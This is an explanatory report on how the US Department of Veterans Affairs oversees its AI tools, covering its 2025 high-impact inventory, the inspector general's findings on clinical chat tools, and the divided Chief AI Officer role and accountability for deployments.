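### High-impact AI in the 2025 inventory

The VA classified 215 of the 367 entries (59 percent) in its 2025 AI inventory as high-impact under that year's federal policy, M-25-21, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). The inventory includes retired projects and others still in development, so the number of high-impact tools in use is probably well below 215.

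For deployed high-impact systems, the inventory tracks safeguards including independent review, monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms. The public can learn from it that a step took place, but not how well the tool performed.

One entry with measured results describes a high-impact tool that fills in parts of the forms claims staff use for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Oliverio writes that the VA reports 98.12 percent accuracy and more than 181,000 forms. If the VA measured accuracy per form, about 3,400 forms contained an error. Staff working without the tool might make more or fewer errors, which is why the comparison that Makridis and colleagues recommended is useful.

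The VA also classified Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact, which required pre-deployment testing and human oversight. In September 2026, Robles reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department was seeking an enterprise contract to expand the tool's use. Alterovitz had described a similar path to Congress, in which a tool starts small and spreads only after pilots.

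### Chat tools in patient care

The VA did not classify VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, even though clinicians were using them for some of the same work as the scribe. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General reported that drafting clinical notes and summarizing patient care were the most common uses in a sample of clinical prompts from VA staff. Of the 135 prompts that staff shared on one internal site, 79 were clinical.

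VA leaders told the inspector general's staff that the tools were like search engines and emphasized each user's responsibility. Worthington's 2024 plan had similarly made staff responsible for the accuracy of any work they did with a language model. According to FedScoop, the inspector general found that leaders had put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical," and that their wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced oversight.

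The leaders had a reasonable case. Nobody can test every request a clinician might type into a chat tool. If the VA made its own tools hard to use, some staff might turn to public ones, where the department loses control of patients' data. OMB had also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers.

But the VA did not have to test every possible request and could have started with the most common clinical ones, such as summarizing a patient's chart. The comparison with a search engine is also weak, because a chat tool writes text that can go straight into a patient's record, while a search engine takes a doctor to a source.

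The VA's method of review made this mistake easier to make. Reviewers assess one use case at a time, but a chat tool is a single product for which staff later find hundreds of uses. The framework was not at fault, since the sample questions that Alterovitz and his colleagues published in 2024 covered whether a language model was a general-purpose tool and how users would document their use of it. By leaving the chat tools out of the high-impact category, the VA avoided the requirements that would have forced it to address such questions.

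The inspector general found that VHA could not identify AI-generated text in records after the fact and had no specific way to report AI-related safety problems. A January 2026 memo had already warned that VHA lacked "a formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks" from generative AI, according to *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns*. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had little contact with the VA's AI leaders, and TechTarget noted that the two teams reported only one meeting. The memo described the danger as potential, but a lack of reported injuries is not very reassuring if nobody can tell which notes a chat tool helped to write.

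The inspector general also found that VHA's program offices and field staff could develop or acquire AI of any kind without formal approval, though they might consult the NAII or the Chief AI Officer's team. This is a serious gap in the layered system that Alterovitz had described two years earlier, because some projects might never reach reviewers. He no longer directed the institute when the inspector general's review began in October 2025, so the findings are not a direct judgment on his decisions.

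The Under Secretary for Health, who leads VHA, agreed in principle with the first of the inspector general's three recommendations, on the use and oversight of chat tools. The Under Secretary fully agreed with the other two, which were to evaluate the tools as high-impact AI with suitable safeguards and to make AI risks part of existing patient safety programs. VHA promised guidance on using chat tools in care and a process for checking their quality. After the January memo, the VA had also increased contact between its AI and patient safety staff and begun working with the Defense Health Agency on a way to report AI-related events. These plans should help with chat tools, but the three recommendations do not directly address field offices' freedom to develop or buy other AI without formal approval.

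## The Chief AI Officer and who answers for a deployment

If a field office can acquire an AI tool without formal approval, it is hard to know who should answer for the tool when it goes wrong. The Chief AI Officer is the obvious candidate, since federal policy created the post to coordinate an agency's AI, but more than one person at the VA has held the title. In January 2024, the department's witnesses could not tell Congress exactly who had final authority over a project.

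### What the job covers

Worthington wrote in his compliance plan that the Chief AI Officer's duty to manage AI's risks under M-24-10 included overseeing the agency's compliance with the federal requirements and keeping the yearly inventory. The officer could also waive a requirement for a particular tool, which was a considerable power for one official.

The 2025 policy kept the post. In an email to colleagues, Worthington listed its duties as managing the inventory, categorizing AI uses, setting the overall strategy and encouraging adoption. He thought OMB wanted the VA to continue what it was doing, but faster.

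So the same person has to promote AI and restrain it. This has an advantage, because colleagues would probably avoid an officer whose only job was to stop them. But an officer judged partly by how much AI the department adopts has a reason to be lenient with a popular tool. The officer is also mostly a coordinator, who runs the process for checking AI while other people build, buy and use it.

### How one title became two

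On July 20, 2023, three months before Biden ordered agencies to have a Chief AI Officer, Alterovitz presented slides that gave his title as "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, VA." By January 29, 2024, Worthington had introduced himself to Congress as the department's Chief AI Officer and Alterovitz as VHA's, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs.

Charles Worthington probably became Chief AI Officer in the autumn of 2023, around the time of Biden's order. At a hearing on September 15, 2025, he said he had been in the role for "about 2 years" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). GovCIO Media's *VA Taps CTO Charles Worthington With Dual AI Chief Role* called the hearing of February 15, 2024 the first public mention of his new title, but he had already used it at the January hearing.

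The VA had not responded to GovCIO Media's request for comment on the personnel moves when the article appeared. One likely reason for the change is that the new federal job covered the whole department, including benefits and cemeteries, while Alterovitz's institute was part of the health system. His 2023 title may also have been used loosely, since the order had not yet defined the job.

The two men divided the work roughly by stage. At the February 2024 hearing, Worthington said that the NAII and VHA's innovation group followed new research and did some of their own. His part of the VA stepped in when a tool was ready for testing with real veterans' data or in clinical use, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs. Alterovitz explained that medical devices instead went through VHA's biomedical engineers.

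This division is clear enough on paper, but Alterovitz also told the committee that research and operations should work together from the beginning, so that the research produces something hospitals can use. He was right, though working together makes it harder to say when responsibility passes from one office to the other. The inspector general later found that the two offices had no formal governance relationship, which suggests that the VA never fully settled the matter.

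At least one VA region has also used the title Chief AI Officer. GovForum's *VA adds Chief AI Officer, VISN 15* reports that Richard "Spencer" Schaefer, previously the network's chief health informatics officer, took the post there. The duties OMB sets belong to the department's officer, so a clinician with a serious complaint about a tool could easily take it to the wrong Chief AI Officer.

### The final call in January 2024

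Rosendale began his questions in January 2024 by saying that many of the VA's AI bodies seemed like "talking shops." He asked who made "the final call" on how the department would use AI.

Alterovitz did not settle that when he described the layers, but the rest of the testimony adds some details. In a written statement, Worthington described the local committees as a way to "empower medical center directors" to set up their own governance. At the national level, NAII staff assessed AI uses against the department's principles, and the Data Governance Council could then look at their work.

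Worthington said the council was able to "assess" the institute's work, which is not quite the same as approving a project. The only clear yes-or-no decision was the authority to operate, which covered security and privacy.

Alterovitz had defended the layers as a way to match the review to the risk. Another of his remarks that day supports local review in particular. He said that fitting AI into the way people work is one of the most complicated parts of using it in health care, and that even having to enter another password interrupts staff's routine. A nurse would notice the extra password on the first day, even if a committee in Washington never did.

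When oversight has several levels, officials at each one can assume that another level has made the decision. The VA could have avoided this with a rule on which level decides what and who can overrule it. Neither witness described such a rule, though OMB had not yet issued its final instructions. Worthington said the VA was setting up a higher committee, which he and the deputy secretary would chair.

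Members also wanted to know who would be responsible after a bad result. In February, Representative Gregory Murphy of North Carolina, a urologist, asked who would be liable if a doctor disagreed with an AI tool's recommendation and something then went wrong. Clancy did not say who would be liable. She replied that keeping a human involved was important, and that the VA's research on predicting the course of prostate cancer was far from being used to tell doctors what to do.

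### Whether the VA had ever rejected a project

In January, Worthington had no example of a rejected project. An example would have shown that a project could be rejected at at least one of these levels. His February reply was about veterans who refused AI, so it does not show whether VA officials had ever rejected a project.

The printed records of the two hearings do not settle the question either. Their contents pages list prepared statements and outside submissions, but no written answers from the VA, though the department may have answered the committee privately. The retirements in the later inventories are unexplained, so they do not settle it.

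The closest example in either hearing concerned access to data. Worthington said VA lawyers had found that some partners in a program called Lighthouse were not complying with federal rules, and the VA had removed them. Representative Self thought removal was far too weak, because a company that had already profited from veterans' data would lose only its place in the program. John Oswalt, a deputy chief information officer, had told him that the VA could cancel contracts and would probably refer egregious cases to the inspector general. Self wanted severe penalties written into contracts from the start.

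Self's concern also applies to AI vendors. Removing a bad tool protects future patients, but it does little to make the company answer for what has already happened.

### The AI Governance Council

By September 2024 the VA had a better answer to Rosendale's question about final decisions. Worthington's compliance plan made a new AI Governance Council the "final approval body" for the yearly inventory and for reviewers' decisions on AI uses. The deputy secretary chaired the council, and the VA's Chief AI Officer and VHA's Chief Digital Health Officer were vice-chairs.

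Alterovitz's institute was now part of VHA's new Digital Health Office, so the head of that office represented the health system in the council's leadership. Alterovitz's post did not come with either vice-chair seat, and the plan does not list VHA's Chief AI Officer among the other key roles, although Alterovitz could still have taken part on VHA's behalf.

After the reviewers finished, each administration or office certified that its part of the inventory was complete and correct, and the council gave final approval. A small AI Operations Directorate under the Chief AI Officer did the daily work. If the directorate disagreed with an office building, buying or using AI, the council would resolve the dispute. This was a clear improvement on January, when the witnesses had not explained how the VA would settle such a disagreement.

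The council's members included the department's privacy, information security and legal officials, as well as the directors of its centers for women and minority veterans. Worthington noted that many members were also responsible for implementing AI in their own offices. They would understand the practical problems but would also be judging one another's projects.

Worthington also did not specify in the plan whether a new high-risk tool needed the council's approval before it went into operation. If the council mainly acted once a year, many deployments would have gone ahead with only the reviewers' approval.

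### When a tool fails review

If a tool did not comply, reviewers would first work with its "owner," the person responsible for it, to correct the problem. If they could not correct it, the VA had three options:

- **Extension:** The VA could ask OMB for up to another year, but had to do so by October 15, 2024.
- **Waiver:** The VA could excuse the tool from a requirement. The owner had to explain in writing why the tool could not meet it, and why meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The Chief AI Officer's staff would track each waiver and review it at least once a year.
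- **Removal:** The VA could deny the tool's authority to operate or block its connection at the edge of the department's network.

As of September 2024, the VA had issued no waivers, but there had been little reason to ask for one yet because the deadline for tools already in use was more than two months away.

The power to cut off a tool matters more, because it helps enforce the other rules. It would work best on software that depends on the VA's network. A hospital device that runs without the network might need a different approach, such as ordering staff to stop using it.

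Worthington wrote that the VA would weigh the benefits and risks of removing an active tool before it chose among the options. That makes sense for a cancer detector that works well but lacks some paperwork. It also gives popular tools a better chance of staying in use. The plan leaves the choice to "reviewers" in one place and to "VA" in another, so it is hard to tell which official would order a removal.

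### New rules and the September 2025 hearing

Released VA emails give some insight into the Chief AI Officer's position inside the department. OMB published its new policy on April 3, 2025, and a week later Worthington drafted a message about it to the AI Governance Council. In *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders*, Worthington (2025) explained that he was following an earlier instruction by asking Karen Brazell, an official, to agree to the message before he sent it. Twelve days later he was still asking for her agreement. He summed up the new policy as "be aggressive in seizing AI opportunity, while implementing common sense safeguards."

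Worthington was a vice-chair of the council under the 2024 plan, but he needed someone else's agreement to tell its members about their new rules. It would be unfair to expect a person in that position to answer alone for everything the department deployed. However, twelve days is not a long delay in a department this size, and redactions hide part of the exchange.

The VA was also slow to update its AI strategy. In February 2024, Miller-Meeks asked whether the VA would publish performance indicators so that Congress and the public could follow its progress on AI. Worthington called this "a great idea." In his compliance plan, he promised an updated strategy by March 2025, but it came out in October.

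At the September 2025 hearing, Worthington was more confident about oversight than he had been in 2024. He said the VA conducted "a thorough agency-level review of each AI use case." Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas, who described the VA's medical centers as 172 separate silos, asked who would decide which companies could touch veterans' data. Worthington pointed to the same review. He also said the VA recorded an owner for each AI use, which would let staff follow up on the tools' accuracy.

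The closest thing to a direct answer Congress has received about who answers for a deployment is a recorded owner, which gives the department a specific person to ask about each tool. But this covers only AI that has been reported, so Worthington's assurance may not extend to tools that field staff acquired without formal approval.

The VA also pointed to clinicians as answerable for a deployment. Evan Carey, the NAII's acting director, told the committee that "VA clinicians are in control of the care that veterans receive." Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois worried about the "massive burden" on providers, who would have to explain Ambient AI Scribe to veterans, check its accuracy and report any problems. Carey said the VA had worked with clinicians on the design from the first day.

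Budzinski had a good point. A doctor can fairly answer for signing an inaccurate note or following a bad suggestion. But a doctor cannot test a model on thousands of patients or find out that it makes more mistakes for women, so the people who chose the tool should answer for that.

### Who holds the posts now

Harris of GAO told the September 2025 hearing that the VA's lack of a permanent chief information officer, the official who leads its technology office, was "hugely problematic." Harris said major technology projects need steady leadership for three to four years. Worthington worked in the technology office, which had lost 931 staff.

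By February 2026, Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence was also acting chief information officer, according to MeriTalk. If the 2024 arrangements still applied, Lawrence led both the council that approved AI and the office that ran much of the department's technology. This may have made decisions faster, but it would have removed a useful check. President Trump later nominated Gary Shatswell as chief information officer. Shatswell told lawmakers that, if confirmed, one of his first tasks would be to create a program management office (Graham, 2026, *VA CIO nominee vows to create program management office*).

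Worthington announced his departure in March 2026, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure*. Kimberly McManus, previously the deputy Chief AI Officer, was acting Chief AI Officer by September 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*, and is the latest known holder of the post.

McManus already knew the program, which should have made the handover easier. But an acting official may find it harder to remove a tool that senior leaders want to keep. McManus said the VA works to ensure that the benefits of anything it deploys "dramatically outweigh the risks," and that not deploying technology also carries a risk.
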